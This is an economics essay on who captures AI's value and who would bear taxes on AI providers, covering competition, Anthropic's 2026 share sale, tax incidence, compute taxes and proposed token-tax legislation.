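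Customers may stay for other reasons too. Staff can lose the skill of working without AI, or get so used to one product that another slows them down. Some people become attached to a model's manner, and user protests led OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o after withdrawing it. A client who cannot judge the quality of legal advice may prefer a provider with a good reputation to a cheaper one.

A provider with loyal customers could also charge for results instead of tokens. Narayanan and Kapur think this is unlikely to happen soon, because results are hard to measure. If a business paid a provider for each customer complaint it resolved, the business could combine several complaints into one, and the provider could close complaints without solving them.

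But lock-in creates lasting economic rent only when rivals cannot make a comparable offer at the start, or when the provider finds ways to charge more than anyone expected. If two providers can make comparable offers, and each expects to earn an extra $300,000 from the haulage firm once it is locked in, each will offer discounts worth up to $300,000 to sign it first. The winner loses money in the early years and earns it back later, so over the whole contract it makes no more than a normal return.

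Lock-in also depends on whether customers can take what they have learned with them. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) modelled a business that gets better with experience at adapting one developer's model, then receives an offer from a new developer. If that experience is also useful with the new model, the first developer finds it harder to keep the business as a customer. Phalippou (2026) points out in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* that Claude already lets users export its memories of them to other assistants, but that replacing a complex system inside a company is much harder than moving one person's memories.

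Evidence from 2026 shows that customers have alternatives and use them. Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, attributes the slower growth of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter to OpenAI's gains in market share, a shortage of computing power and some businesses' move to cheaper open models. Five customers supply a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, which gives them strong bargaining power. However, the number of businesses that spend more than $1 million a year on Claude rose from under 100 to 1,900 in a year. Most of these businesses are too new as customers for anyone to judge their loyalty, and Damodaran says that no downturn has yet tested it.

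### How many providers can the market support?

Prices in Bertrand's model don't cover fixed costs. If two providers have each spent $10 billion on training, a price of $4 per million tokens covers the computing but none of the training. Eventually one must leave or both must charge more. Premise 2 therefore holds only if competition is weak enough for providers to recover their costs but strong enough to leave them little beyond a normal return.

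Korinek and Vipra think the cost of training could push the market towards a few companies or even one. In the example below, three providers each start by spending $10 billion a year on training, and together their customers pay $30 billion a year above the cost of computing. Each year, training costs then grow by a factor of 2.4, as Epoch AI estimates, while the amount available to cover them doubles.

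| Year | Available to cover training | Training cost per provider | Providers that can cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 billion | $10 billion | 3 |
| 2 | $60 billion | $24 billion | 2 |
| 3 | $120 billion | $58 billion | 2 |
| 4 | $240 billion | $138 billion | 1 |

If the amount available tripled each year instead, the market could support five providers by year 4. So the number of providers that survive depends on whether demand or training costs grow faster. Recently demand has grown faster, at least for Anthropic, whose revenue in the first half of 2026 was about fourteen times what it was a year earlier.

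Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the online platforms of the early 2000s, where many companies lost money for years until one or a few survivors could charge high prices. But they note that a ChatGPT user, unlike a Facebook user, gains little when other people join. User data can improve a model, though it is not the main source of improvement.

So far the market has become more crowded at the top. The first draft of their paper, in September 2023, described an industry in which OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. By November 2024, sixteen companies had models that beat the original GPT-4. They measured the gaps with a leaderboard now called Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers. If one model scores Δ points more than another, its chance of winning a comparison is

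1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

In November 2024, OpenAI ranked first on Arena and Anthropic fourth. They were 54 points apart, which gave OpenAI a 57.7% chance of winning a comparison between the two. In March 2026, Anthropic was first and OpenAI fourth, and Phalippou reports a gap of only 22 points, which implies a 53.2% chance for Anthropic. But Arena mostly shows which answers people like, so it may miss larger differences on long and difficult tasks.

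The gap between frontier and open-weight models may be widening. In a comment on Garicano and Saa-Requejo's essay, a commenter who co-wrote an earlier proposal for a European AI laboratory argues that Chinese open models are falling further behind and score worse in independent tests than their makers report. The commenter cites a US government evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. If so, Chinese open models now do less to hold down frontier prices. American companies can put more pressure on those prices by releasing capable open-weight models of their own, as OpenAI did in August 2025.

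One provider might also pull away because its AI helps develop the next model. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop. Suppose rivals always take six months to copy the leader's advances. If AI makes everyone's research four times as fast, those six months contain two years of progress at the old speed. The leader's advantage in quality is then much larger, even though rivals are still six months behind, so it can charge more. If AI eventually improves itself without human help, Korinek and Vipra think the first company to achieve this could become a monopolist.

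Narayanan and Kapur consider such a runaway lead highly implausible, partly because knowledge has spread so quickly between companies. But rivals learn a good deal from using and testing each other's products, so past diffusion is weaker evidence if a company keeps its improved models to itself. Their disagreement with Korinek and Vipra is over whether rivals can copy improvements faster than AI can produce them.

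### A provider that keeps its best model

Premise 2 depends on providers selling their models, but a provider could instead keep its best model and use it to run its own businesses. The researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Narayanan and Kapur cite, predicts a step in this direction, with leading companies letting their sales of plain model access decline to protect their more profitable products. OpenAI has already given customers unequal access by letting Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley use GPT-4 before other companies could.

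In the earlier insurer example, the provider kept only $500 of the $90,500 that AI created each year, and competition passed most of the rest to the insurer's customers. If the provider ran an insurer and nobody else had a comparable model, rival insurers' costs and prices would not change. The provider could match their prices and keep nearly all of the $90,500.

Fierce competition in selling AI makes this choice more attractive. A provider that stops selling gives up its profit from sales, which might be $3 billion a year in a less competitive market but is almost nothing under Bertrand competition. It also loses revenue that helps pay for its next model, and its customers will go to its rivals. So the plan works only if the model it keeps is well ahead of anything on sale.

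How much the provider could keep would vary with the business:

- In **drugs**, AI might find a promising molecule in days, but the company would still need years of clinical trials, regulators' approval and a way to reach doctors. Once it had a patent, it could keep its profits even after rivals had equally good AI.
- In **software**, the company could launch products quickly, but so could rivals once their models caught up. Prices would then fall and customers would get most of the gain.
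- In **trading**, secrecy is essential, because a profitable strategy stops working when everyone uses it. Much of the profit comes from other traders' losses, though, and large trades move prices against the trader. Total earnings could therefore be small compared with the value AI creates elsewhere.

Such a company would be both provider and adopting firm, so premise 1's distinction between what the two receive would no longer apply. If it sold no AI, a tax on AI sales would collect nothing from it, and its profits would look like those of any other drug company or investment fund.

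### What investors expect

Anthropic's share sale put a price on these possibilities. A simple formula connects the value of a company to the profit its shareholders expect:

value = yearly profit / (discount rate − growth rate)

If investors require a return 4 percentage points above the growth rate of profit, a company worth $1.5 trillion must earn $60 billion a year for its shareholders, and one worth $2 trillion must earn $80 billion. Anthropic's valuation moved across that whole range within about a day, according to prices reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

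| Anthropic's shares, November 2026 | Price | Company's value | Yearly profit implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale price | $83.00 | $1.5 trillion | $60 billion |
| First trade | $111.50 | about $2.0 trillion | about $80 billion |
| End of first day | $97.17 | about $1.75 trillion | about $70 billion |

These figures assume that the profits start now. If shareholders require a return of 10% a year and receive nothing for the first ten years, a value of $1.5 trillion today has to grow to $3.9 trillion by the end of that period, which would take a yearly profit of about $156 billion. *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’* (Dina, 2026) reports a calculation by the research firm New Constructs that a value of $2 trillion would require profits twice as large as Nvidia's by 2035.

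Investors are betting against premise 2. By the end of June they had put $141 billion into Anthropic, and the November sales totaled $119.5 billion. If competition left the company with only a normal return, it would be worth roughly what they had put in, about $260 billion. The other $1.2 trillion or so of its value is the present value of the economic rent they expect. Part of that compensates investors for the risk that the company they backed would fail, as in the earlier example of ten AI companies.

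The price is a poor forecast because most of the possible outcomes are very far from the average. A company with a one-in-five chance of being worth $7.5 trillion and a four-in-five chance of being worth nothing is worth $1.5 trillion on average, but it will most likely never pay profit tax. Damodaran's estimate of $1.48 trillion assumes about $1 trillion of revenue in 2036 and an operating margin of about 27%. He puts the worst case for revenue at $200 billion and the best at $1.5 trillion, according to 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026), a Chinese report on his valuation. New Constructs thinks the company may be worth $144 billion, less than a tenth of his figure.

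Investors also value companies by comparing them with others. Before the sale, Euronext carried a report that people involved were considering Palantir, Cloudflare and SpaceX as comparisons for Anthropic. Palantir's shares were worth 53 times its expected revenue for the year, and the other two companies' about 42 times. If investors are overpaying for all technology companies, pricing Anthropic this way would overvalue it too. Anthropic also sold only about 6% of its shares, so the price may reflect what the most enthusiastic buyers would pay. Nordhaus found that investors in the late 1990s had greatly overestimated how much value technology companies would keep from their innovations.

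Premise 1 can still be true even if investors are right about Anthropic. A profit of $156 billion is about 0.5% of the $30 trillion the world pays for white-collar work, roughly the provider's share in the insurer's example. So Anthropic could justify its valuation without keeping a large share of AI's value, provided the total becomes enormous. But if AI's yearly benefits stayed in the hundreds of billions of dollars, where the studies of American households and businesses suggest they are now, Anthropic could earn $156 billion only by keeping a large share of them.

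### If AI replaces most work

The stakes are highest if AI can do nearly all the work that people do. According to *Korinek & Lockwood — Public Finance in the Age of AI*, an online summary of a 2026 paper by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, the most a government can raise by taxing labour falls towards zero as a share of output when capital's share of income approaches 100%. Income would go to the owners of whatever replaces the workers, and companies at several layers of the AI industry could capture it.

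Suppose a server that costs $10,000 a year to own and run can do the work of an employee who earns $60,000. If many equally good models can run on it but servers are scarce, employers will bid nearly $60,000 a year to use a server. The model's provider gets almost nothing, because the employer can choose another model. The server's owner gets an economic rent of about $50,000 a year. When the owner buys its next server, the chip maker can charge more and take much of that rent, unless a competitor offers a better deal.

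If manufacturers can eventually build as many servers as anyone wants, competition brings the yearly price of a server down to about $10,000. The economic rent on servers disappears, and customers receive the savings as lower prices. Many of those customers will have lost most of their wages, because people who still do the same work as a server can't charge much more than $10,000 a year for it. Server owners earn only a normal return on each server, but their total income may be very large because the economy uses so many.

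The provider collects the $50,000 only if its model is the only one that can do the work. Korinek and Vipra point out that if AI can do any job, the market for AI models becomes the whole economy. A lasting monopoly over the best model would then be worth far more than any company is today, and premise 2 would be false.

If several providers survive, the income is more likely to go to suppliers and cloud companies. Chips may not always be the scarce input. Phalippou cites a forecast that data centres will use 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 415 in 2024. He also reports that local opposition blocked or delayed 45 American data-centre projects, worth about $68 billion, in the second quarter of 2026. If chips become plentiful while suitable sites remain scarce, owners of land with planning permission and a strong grid connection could collect much of the rent that chip makers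 earn now.

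## Who would bear a tax on AI providers

If Congress taxed every token that Anthropic sells, Anthropic could pass the cost to customers by raising its prices, pass it to suppliers by pressing them for cheaper computing, or leave it with shareholders by accepting a smaller profit. Premise 3, however, covers only providers and users.

### Dividing a tax between buyers and sellers

In a competitive market, the split depends on how strongly each side responds to price. Demand elasticity is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. Supply elasticity is the percentage by which sellers increase output when they receive 1% more. For a small tax on each unit sold,

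buyers' share of the tax = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Suppose a million tokens cost $10 before a $1 tax, supply elasticity is 3 and demand elasticity is 1. Buyers bear three-quarters of the tax, so the price rises to $10.75 and sellers keep $9.75. Buyers purchase 7.5% fewer tokens because each costs 7.5% more. Sellers receive 2.5% less per token and, with an elasticity of 3, also cut output by 7.5%, so supply still matches demand. Collecting the tax from buyers instead would leave both sides' shares the same, because buyers would pay $9.75 to the seller and $1 to the government.

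If providers can serve any number of customers at the same cost per token, as in the Bertrand model, supply is infinitely elastic and buyers bear the whole tax. The price equals the cost, so a provider that absorbed any of the tax would lose money.

In a chip shortage, providers would bear most of the tax at first. If they can hardly increase their output at any price, supply elasticity might be 0.25, and buyers would bear only 20% of the tax. Because each server would then earn them less, providers would offer less for new ones, which might shift part of the tax to Nvidia or the memory makers. That can happen only if these suppliers have no better customers elsewhere. If only one country charges the tax, Nvidia can sell its chips in another at the old price.

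### When one provider sets the price

Suppose a single provider spends $4 on computing for every million tokens and sells 100 blocks of a million tokens at $8 each, for a profit of $400. The government then imposes a tax of $2 per block. How much of the tax the provider passes on to customers depends on how they respond as the price rises.

With linear demand, each $1 increase in price reduces sales by the same amount, in this example 25 blocks, and nobody buys at $12. The provider's most profitable price is halfway between its cost and $12. A $2 tax adds $2 to that cost, so it raises the price by $1.

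With constant-elasticity demand, each 1% increase loses the same percentage of sales. If ε is the elasticity, the provider's best price is

price = cost × ε / (ε − 1)

With an elasticity of 2, the provider charges double its cost. The tax raises the cost from $4 to $6, so the price rises from $8 to $12.

| Effect of a $2 tax | Many providers, linear demand | Monopolist, linear demand | Monopolist, constant elasticity |
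|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $4 to $6 | $8 to $9 | $8 to $12 |
| Pass-through | 100% | 50% | 200% |
| Blocks sold | 200 to 150 | 100 to 75 | 100 to 44 |
| Profit | none | $400 to $225 | $400 to $267 |
| Tax revenue | $300 | $150 | $89 |

The monopolist that raises its price by twice the tax still loses a third of its profit, because its sales fall by more than half. Its customers lose another $267 of consumer surplus, so together they lose $400 while the government collects $89. Taxing a monopolist's sales is especially wasteful because its high price already keeps sales too low.

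Demand elasticity is 2 at the original price of $8 in both monopoly columns, so customers' responses to small price changes today cannot show which column is closer to the truth. AI providers have several rivals, so their pass-through also depends on whether each expects the others to raise prices too.

### Taxing profit or taxing sales

A tax on pure profit doesn't give the provider a reason to change its price. The monopolist with linear demand earns $400 at a price of $8 and would earn $375 at $9. After a 21% profit tax, it keeps $316 at $8 and would keep about $296 at $9, so $8 is still better. A token tax of $2 per unit makes $9 the better price, because the provider then keeps $225 at $9 and only $200 at $8.

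A percentage tax on sales also raises the price, unless serving another customer costs nothing. With a 20% sales tax, this provider's best price is $8.50. If its computing were free, its best price would be $6 with or without the tax, since the tax would take a fifth of whatever it earned. Showing one more search advertisement costs almost nothing, so a sales tax on advertising can work much like a profit tax. An AI provider pays for computing each time it answers a question, so it has more reason to pass a sales tax on to customers.

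A real profit tax may also take part of the normal return. If it does, companies build fewer data centres, and AI eventually costs more. Michel argues that taxes on capital also lower wages, because they leave workers with fewer and older tools. In the United States, companies can deduct the cost of equipment immediately, which removes much of this problem.

As in the insurer's case, a sales tax on Anthropic could raise more than the company's profit if users paid most of it. A 10% tax on its $17 billion of sales in the third quarter of 2026 would have raised about $1.5 billion, even if the tax had reduced those sales by a tenth. Its profit that quarter was about $1.4 billion, excluding the charge for donations. So premise 3's claim that "taxing providers raises little" holds for taxes on their profits, but not for every tax they send to the government.

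If premise 1 is correct, users receive more of AI's value than providers do, so taxing users may even be an advantage. But a sales tax depends on what people spend, not on what they gain. Two subscribers who each pay $20 a month would owe the same tax, even if one would give up AI for $25 and the other would refuse $500.

### What happened to digital services taxes

The closest precedents are digital services taxes, which several European countries charge on the revenue of large digital companies. France, Italy and Spain charge 3% and Britain 2%. Governments introduced these taxes because such companies often pay little profit tax in the countries where their customers live.

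Some of the companies quickly raised their prices. Amazon announced it would raise various fees for British sellers by 2%, a year after announcing a similar increase in France, according to *Who Will Ultimately Pay the UK Digital Services Tax* by the Tax Foundation, an American think tank. The Tax Foundation also reports that Apple and Google passed on the British tax. Google adds a separate charge for advertisements shown in countries with such taxes.

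A surcharge doesn't prove that customers bear the tax, because the company might have raised its prices anyway or might offset the surcharge with larger discounts. Banning surcharges would not protect customers, since the company could raise its ordinary prices instead. Maryland banned surcharges for its digital advertising tax, but an appeals court struck down the ban in August 2025 because it restricted what companies could tell customers about the tax, as Brookings' *What is a digital ad tax* explains.

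Langenmayr and Muddasani (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Navigating the Amazon*. They found that in most countries Amazon raised the fees it charges other sellers by roughly the full amount of the tax. In an earlier draft (2025), they estimated an average increase of only half the tax. There they compared fees for storing, packing and delivering goods in Britain, France, Spain and Italy with those in Germany, which had no such tax. Fees rose by more than the tax in Britain and by the full tax in France and Spain, but hardly at all in Italy. Amazon may have absorbed part of the Italian tax because its business there was less established.

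In the 2025 draft, Langenmayr and Muddasani also compared the prices of identical products sold by outside sellers, whose fees to Amazon are taxed, and by Amazon itself, whose direct sales are not. The outside sellers' prices rose by 0.8% to 2.6%. In France, Spain and Britain, shoppers paid an extra 1.1 to 2.7 euros or pounds for each euro or pound of tax Amazon owed. Langenmayr and Muddasani suggest that rounding and increases in other Amazon fees partly explain why shoppers paid more than the tax.

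Books provided a useful check because French and Spanish law fixes the prices of new books. In those countries, the researchers found no increase for books but a clear one for other goods. In Britain, where shops can set their own book prices, the prices of books and other goods rose by similar amounts. However, Amazon competes with the outside sellers. If it cut its own prices in response to their increases, the gap between its prices and theirs would overstate those increases.

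Tsai (2021), in *Incidence of Platform Fees*, found much less pass-through to shoppers. Using two Amazon fee increases that applied only to some products, Tsai estimated that shoppers paid about 45% of the increase and sellers paid the rest. If Amazon passes on a whole €1 of tax and Tsai's split holds, shoppers pay 45 cents, sellers pay 55 cents and Amazon pays nothing. A forecast for the French tax, cited by the Tax Foundation, put 55% of the cost on shoppers, 40% on sellers and 5% on digital companies. The estimates differ mainly in how shoppers and sellers share the cost, and the platform's share is small in each case.

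AI providers might not be able to pass on as much of a tax as Amazon did. The European taxes apply only to companies with worldwide revenue above €750 million, or £500 million in Britain. Under a similar rule for AI, customers could move to small providers that owe no tax, or run open-weight models on their own hardware. A tax on every seller would leave customers fewer ways to avoid it, so providers could pass on more of it.

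The form of the tax would also affect competition. A tax of $1 per million output tokens would raise the price of Claude Opus 4.6 from $25 to $26 (4%) and the price of MiniMax M2.5 from $1.15 to $2.15 (87%). In the earlier examples, the law firm would pay 10 cents more to review a contract, while the bill for the shop that sorts its emails with MiniMax would rise from $115 to $215. A 4% sales tax would add the same $1 to Claude's price but less than 5 cents to MiniMax's. A token tax would therefore weaken the competition from cheap models that helps hold down the price of expensive ones.

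### How AI users respond to higher prices

The available estimates of demand elasticity come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between AI models by changing one line of code. *State of AI* (2026), a study of its data, found that models priced 10% lower were used only 0.5% to 0.7% more. This comparison understates the effect of price because more expensive models are usually better, which also attracts customers.

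In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) estimated an elasticity of about 0.7 for a typical model, after adjusting for models' scores on ability tests and for features such as speed. This is probably still too low, since expensive models may have advantages that the tests don't measure. Their other methods, including working backwards from providers' profit margins, gave values of up to about 2.

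An elasticity below 1 is also doubtful because it would mean that a provider could raise its price by 10% and lose less than 10% of its sales, so it would take in more money and spend less on computing. Either customers are more sensitive to price than an elasticity of 0.7 implies, or providers are charging less than they could in order to grow.

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) compared companies that sell access to the same open-weight model, which avoided much of the problem of differences in quality. They found short-run price elasticities of demand just above 1. None of these studies used randomized price changes.

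All three also count customers who switch from one model or seller to another. A tax on every provider would make switching less useful, so total AI use would probably fall by less than these numbers suggest, at least at first. Over several years, businesses could respond more strongly by redesigning their work to use less AI.

Who bears the tax depends more on whether chips are in short supply than on the uncertain elasticity of demand. If supply elasticity is 4, buyers bear 85% of the tax when demand elasticity is 0.7 and 67% when it is 2. If a shortage reduces supply elasticity to 0.25, those shares fall to 26% and 11%. These supply elasticities are illustrative, but they show why the same tax could fall mainly on the industry during a shortage and mainly on buyers after it ends.

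Users might not notice that they were paying the tax. Zhang and colleagues found that providers rarely change a model's price after launch, but new models offer far more for the money. The price of a given level of ability falls by about 71% a year, so a 10% tax that providers passed on in full would offset about four weeks of falling prices. Providers could build the tax into the price of their next model, and users would bear it by seeing prices fall slightly later than they otherwise would have.

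### Why economists object to taxing inputs

Much AI use is by businesses making other products, and economists object to taxing what businesses buy from each other. In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved that, under certain conditions, a government should tax final goods and leave the goods used in production untaxed. The result holds even if the government needs a lot of revenue and wants to redistribute income.

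Suppose an insurer can process a claim with $5 of AI or $6 of a clerk's time. A $2 tax on AI makes the clerk cheaper, so the insurer stops using AI. The tax raises nothing and wastes $1 per claim. If the government instead charges $1 on the insurance policy, the insurer uses AI and its total cost is still $6. Customers pay the same price as under the AI tax, but the government collects $1.

The clerk's $6 is a real saving only if he can do something equally valuable elsewhere. Diamond and Mirrlees assume the government can tax each kind of work and each final good at its own rate, so it can protect people like the clerk without discouraging AI. They also assume it can tax away any pure profit.

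Taxes on inputs can also pile up when the government charges them at several stages. In this example, a data centre, an AI provider and an insurer each add $100 of their own costs, and each owes 10% on its sales.

| Stage | Paid for inputs | Own costs | Tax | Selling price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | none | $100 | $10.00 | $110.00 |
| AI provider | $110 | $100 | $21.00 | $231.00 |
| Insurer | $231 | $100 | $33.10 | $364.10 |

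The nominal 10% tax raises $64.10, or 21% of the underlying $300 cost. If one company did all three jobs, it would owe only $30. A provider with its own data centre could sell to the insurer for $220 instead of $231, even if it were no more efficient. The tax would therefore favour Google over a provider that rents most of its computing. The Tax Foundation makes a similar objection to digital services taxes, because small businesses can't build their own search engines or booking sites and must buy these services.

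### The dispute over compute taxes

A compute tax is a tax on computing power, such as AI chips or time on servers. The economist Brian Albrecht uses Diamond and Mirrlees's result to argue against it in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Economic Forces, 2026). Computing goes into drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, so taxing it would make them more expensive. He quotes Korinek and Lockwood's comparison with "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". Michel, who writes for the Cato Institute, agrees, and adds that the burden on a product would depend arbitrarily on how many stages it took to produce. In *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, ITIF, a technology policy think tank, expects the tax to discourage small firms most and to push data centres abroad.

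Albrecht warns that costs compound along the supply chain, so that a 10% tariff on imported car parts can become a 30% tax on the finished car. A tax charged only once does not compound. If computing makes up 5% of an insurer's costs, a 10% compute tax raises its total costs by 0.5%. Costs would compound if the government taxed chips, then computing and then tokens. The argument about waste is stronger, because even a single tax can lead a business to choose a more expensive method.

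Albrecht also thinks the government might have reason to subsidise computing, because the makers of a general-purpose technology don't receive all the benefits of improving it. But he doubts that anyone knows enough to set the subsidy well. A tax would also be hard to apply, because the law would have to distinguish AI from video games and ordinary cloud services.

Supporters of a compute tax base their best reply on revenue on the assumption about pure profit. In the earlier example, a scarce server cost $10,000 a year to run and did work worth $60,000, so its owner could charge nearly $60,000. If the government charged $10,000 a year for the server's use, employers still would not pay more than $60,000 in total, so the owner would receive about $50,000 and keep the server running. The government would get part of the rent without changing how anyone worked. This could be useful if the rent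 otherwise went to a company whose profits the government could not tax.

But the case depends on the shortage and on the server staying in the country. Once servers were plentiful and cost $10,000 a year, the same tax would double the price and stop every use worth less than $20,000. During the shortage, the tax would reduce the reward for building more servers. Michel agrees that governments should tax returns above the normal level, but he thinks existing taxes on profits and capital income already do so. Gordon and Patel think the present system does this badly. So the choice between a compute tax and a profit tax depends partly on how well the government can collect the profit tax.

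Faivre and Cen (2026) argue in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that governments may want to tax AI to discourage harm, to compensate people it harms or to pay for regulation. If the purpose is to reduce a harmful activity, the tax may work by raising prices for users. A tax on data centres' electricity, for example, might lead a provider to design models that use less of it. If the provider raised its prices instead, customers would use less AI, which would also save electricity.

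Diamond and Mirrlees's result does not rule out a token tax that corrects for pollution or other harm to third parties, because their basic model has no such harm. Suppose producing a million tokens imposes 5 cents of costs on a data centre's neighbours. A 5-cent tax makes the provider take those costs into account, so businesses waste less overall. But 5 cents is only 0.2% of a $25 price, so this argument would not justify a large token tax.

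A tax should also fall on the activity that causes the harm. Faivre and Cen point out that a token tax misses the electricity that companies use to train models. A tax on purchases of computing covers training but encourages large companies to build their own data centres. A tax on electricity covers both training and company-owned data centres, although it can be hard to separate AI from a data centre's other work. For harms such as discrimination or loss of privacy, Faivre and Cen doubt that any tax is suitable, because it could imply that a company may violate people's rights if it pays enough.

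Job losses are harder to handle than electricity. In the insurer's case, the government lost about $17,000 a year in tax when AI replaced two clerks who found no other work. Recovering that from the insurer's $10,000 AI bill would take a tax of 170%. The insurer would still save $73,000, so the clerks would lose their jobs anyway, but the government would have money to help them. The same tax would stop a law firm from spending $10,000 on AI that brought in $15,000 of extra work and replaced nobody. Faivre and Cen recognise that a tax on AI use also discourages uses that help workers.

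Paying for regulation would take much less money. Faivre and Cen report that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, has asked Congress for $73 million to develop tests and standards for AI in 2027. A levy of about 0.1% on Anthropic's sales, at their third-quarter rate, would cover it. Users might well pay the levy, but one that small would hardly affect which tools a business chose.

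## What taxes on providers' profits, sales and shares would raise

How much a government could collect from an AI provider today depends almost entirely on which tax base it chooses. The table applies three taxes to Anthropic, the first two using its accounts for the first nine months of 2026 and the third using its stock-market value in November.

| Tax | What it applies to | Yield |
|---|---|---|
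| 21% of operating profit | a loss of $1.26 billion | nothing |
| 3% of sales | $33.24 billion | about $1 billion |
| One-time levy of half the shares | a company worth $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion | shares worth $750 billion to $1 trillion |

The government would collect the levy on shares once and the other two taxes every year. On the assumptions used earlier, a value of $1.5 trillion implies profits equivalent to $60 billion a year, growing over time. Half of the shares would therefore be a claim on $30 billion a year. Anthropic has no such profits yet, so the government would have to wait for them or sell the shares to someone willing to wait.

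A 3% sales tax raises more than a 21% profit tax only when profit is below about 14% of sales. If Anthropic reaches the $1 trillion of revenue and 27% margin that Damodaran forecasts for 2036, the sales tax would raise $30 billion and the profit tax about $57 billion.

### The whole industry

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable, according to Ramzanali. Raising the rate would therefore bring in nothing from them for now.

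Anthropic and OpenAI together had sales of about $108 billion a year at their third-quarter rates. A 3% tax on those sales would raise about $3.2 billion a year, and users would probably pay much of it. Google and Microsoft don't report their AI sales in full, but even if including them doubled the yield, the tax would raise little more than 0.1% of federal revenue, which exceeds $5 trillion a year.

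The levy on shares looks far larger. Senator Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that half the shares in the largest American AI companies would be worth $7 trillion. Paying out 5% of that each year would cost $350 billion, which is more than $1,000 for every American and roughly 6% of federal revenue.

But most of the $7 trillion would come from companies other than AI providers. If Anthropic is valued at $1.5 trillion, half of it would supply about a ninth of the total. Osmonbekov describes the levy as falling on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but the text of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* also covers companies that run AI data centres or make AI chips, if they have more than $200 million a year in AI sales. Much of the fund would therefore consist of shares in suppliers such as Nvidia.

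Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, by Ramzanali's count, though they will pay some of that later. The total is more than twenty times what the 3% tax on Anthropic and OpenAI would raise. TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026) reports a projection by John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre. They find that existing taxes could raise up to $216 billion more in 2030 if AI makes the economy grow rapidly.

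### A formula for the yield

For a tax on profits, the yield is

yield = value created × providers' share × tax rate

The table applies this to $3 trillion of yearly value, about a tenth of US GDP. The last column adds the tax that shareholders owe. Michel gives a top federal rate of 23.8% on dividends and capital gains. If a company pays 21% of its profit in tax and distributes the other 79%, the two taxes together take up to 39.8% of the profit.

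| Providers' share | Providers' profit | Company tax at 21% | Company and shareholder tax at 39.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | $66 billion | $14 billion | $26 billion |
| 7% | $210 billion | $44 billion | $84 billion |
| 20% | $600 billion | $126 billion | $239 billion |

The first row uses Nordhaus's estimate of what innovators keep over the whole life of an innovation, so applying it to a single year is only an illustration. His central estimate for the first year is 7%. Providers that kept releasing better models would keep a share between the two, because some of their customers' gains would come from new models and some from older ideas that everyone had copied.

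A 21% tax on providers' profits would raise $404 billion, as much as the whole US corporate tax, only if providers kept 64% of the $3 trillion as profit.

A sales tax applies to what customers pay, so it raises money whether or not the providers make a profit. If customers pay $300 billion for AI that creates $3 trillion of value, a 3% tax raises $9 billion.

### Representative Casar's bill

Ten of the 34 options on Ramzanali's list are taxes on AI companies and their products. The most detailed token tax now in Congress is the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, introduced in August with two colleagues. Neither the bill's official record nor Casar's announcement includes a revenue estimate.

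According to *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill by the legislation-tracking service PRIA, a company would pay the larger of 2% of the market value of the tokens its models process and 3% of its revenue from AI services and certain deals with related companies. These rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5%, and both rise with unemployment above that level. The bill measures unemployment by U-4, which adds to the official count people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none.

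According to TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, Casar told the New York Times that the second calculation would stop companies from gaming the tax by changing what they call a token. If a provider sells every token at its market price, 3% of revenue is always more than 2% of the tokens' value. The token calculation applies only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue, as they might be for a company with many free users. For example, a provider that takes in $10 billion and gives away use that would have sold for $8 billion would pay $360 million on its tokens instead of $300 million on its revenue.

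In principle, the token calculation could also apply to a provider that stopped selling its best model and used it to run its own businesses. But those tokens would have no market price, so the company and the tax authority would have to argue over their value.

For open-weight models, the company that deploys the model would pay the tax, but only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs, as Casar's office explains in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). This would stop companies from avoiding the tax by switching to open-weight models, but officials would have to decide why a company has fewer staff. For example, if a shop sorts its emails with an open model and doesn't replace a clerk who retires, it would be unclear whether the shop owes the tax.

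The money would pay for public jobs in areas such as housing, child care and elder care. At third-quarter sales, the $3.2 billion from Anthropic and OpenAI would fund about 40,000 jobs, if each cost $80,000 a year including health insurance and administration. A rise of one percentage point in US unemployment means about 1.7 million more people are out of work. Employing them all would cost $136 billion a year, more than the two companies' total sales.

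Sales would presumably be much higher by the time AI had caused mass unemployment. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, argues that the tax will raise little if Silicon Valley is wrong about job losses, and that the country will need the money if it is right. But AI is usually much cheaper than the people it replaces. In the earlier example, an insurer replaced two clerks with AI that cost $10,000. A 3% tax on that spending would raise $300, while two public jobs would cost $160,000. To cover the difference, the programme would need the tax from more than 500 other businesses that spent as much on AI and replaced nobody.

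Casar's office also expects the tax to save jobs by making automation less attractive. At 3% it would save very few, since the insurer would still gain almost $90,000 a year by using AI. Gordon and Patel point out that saving jobs conflicts with raising money, because a tax high enough to discourage AI use shrinks its own base.

### Token taxes without a rate

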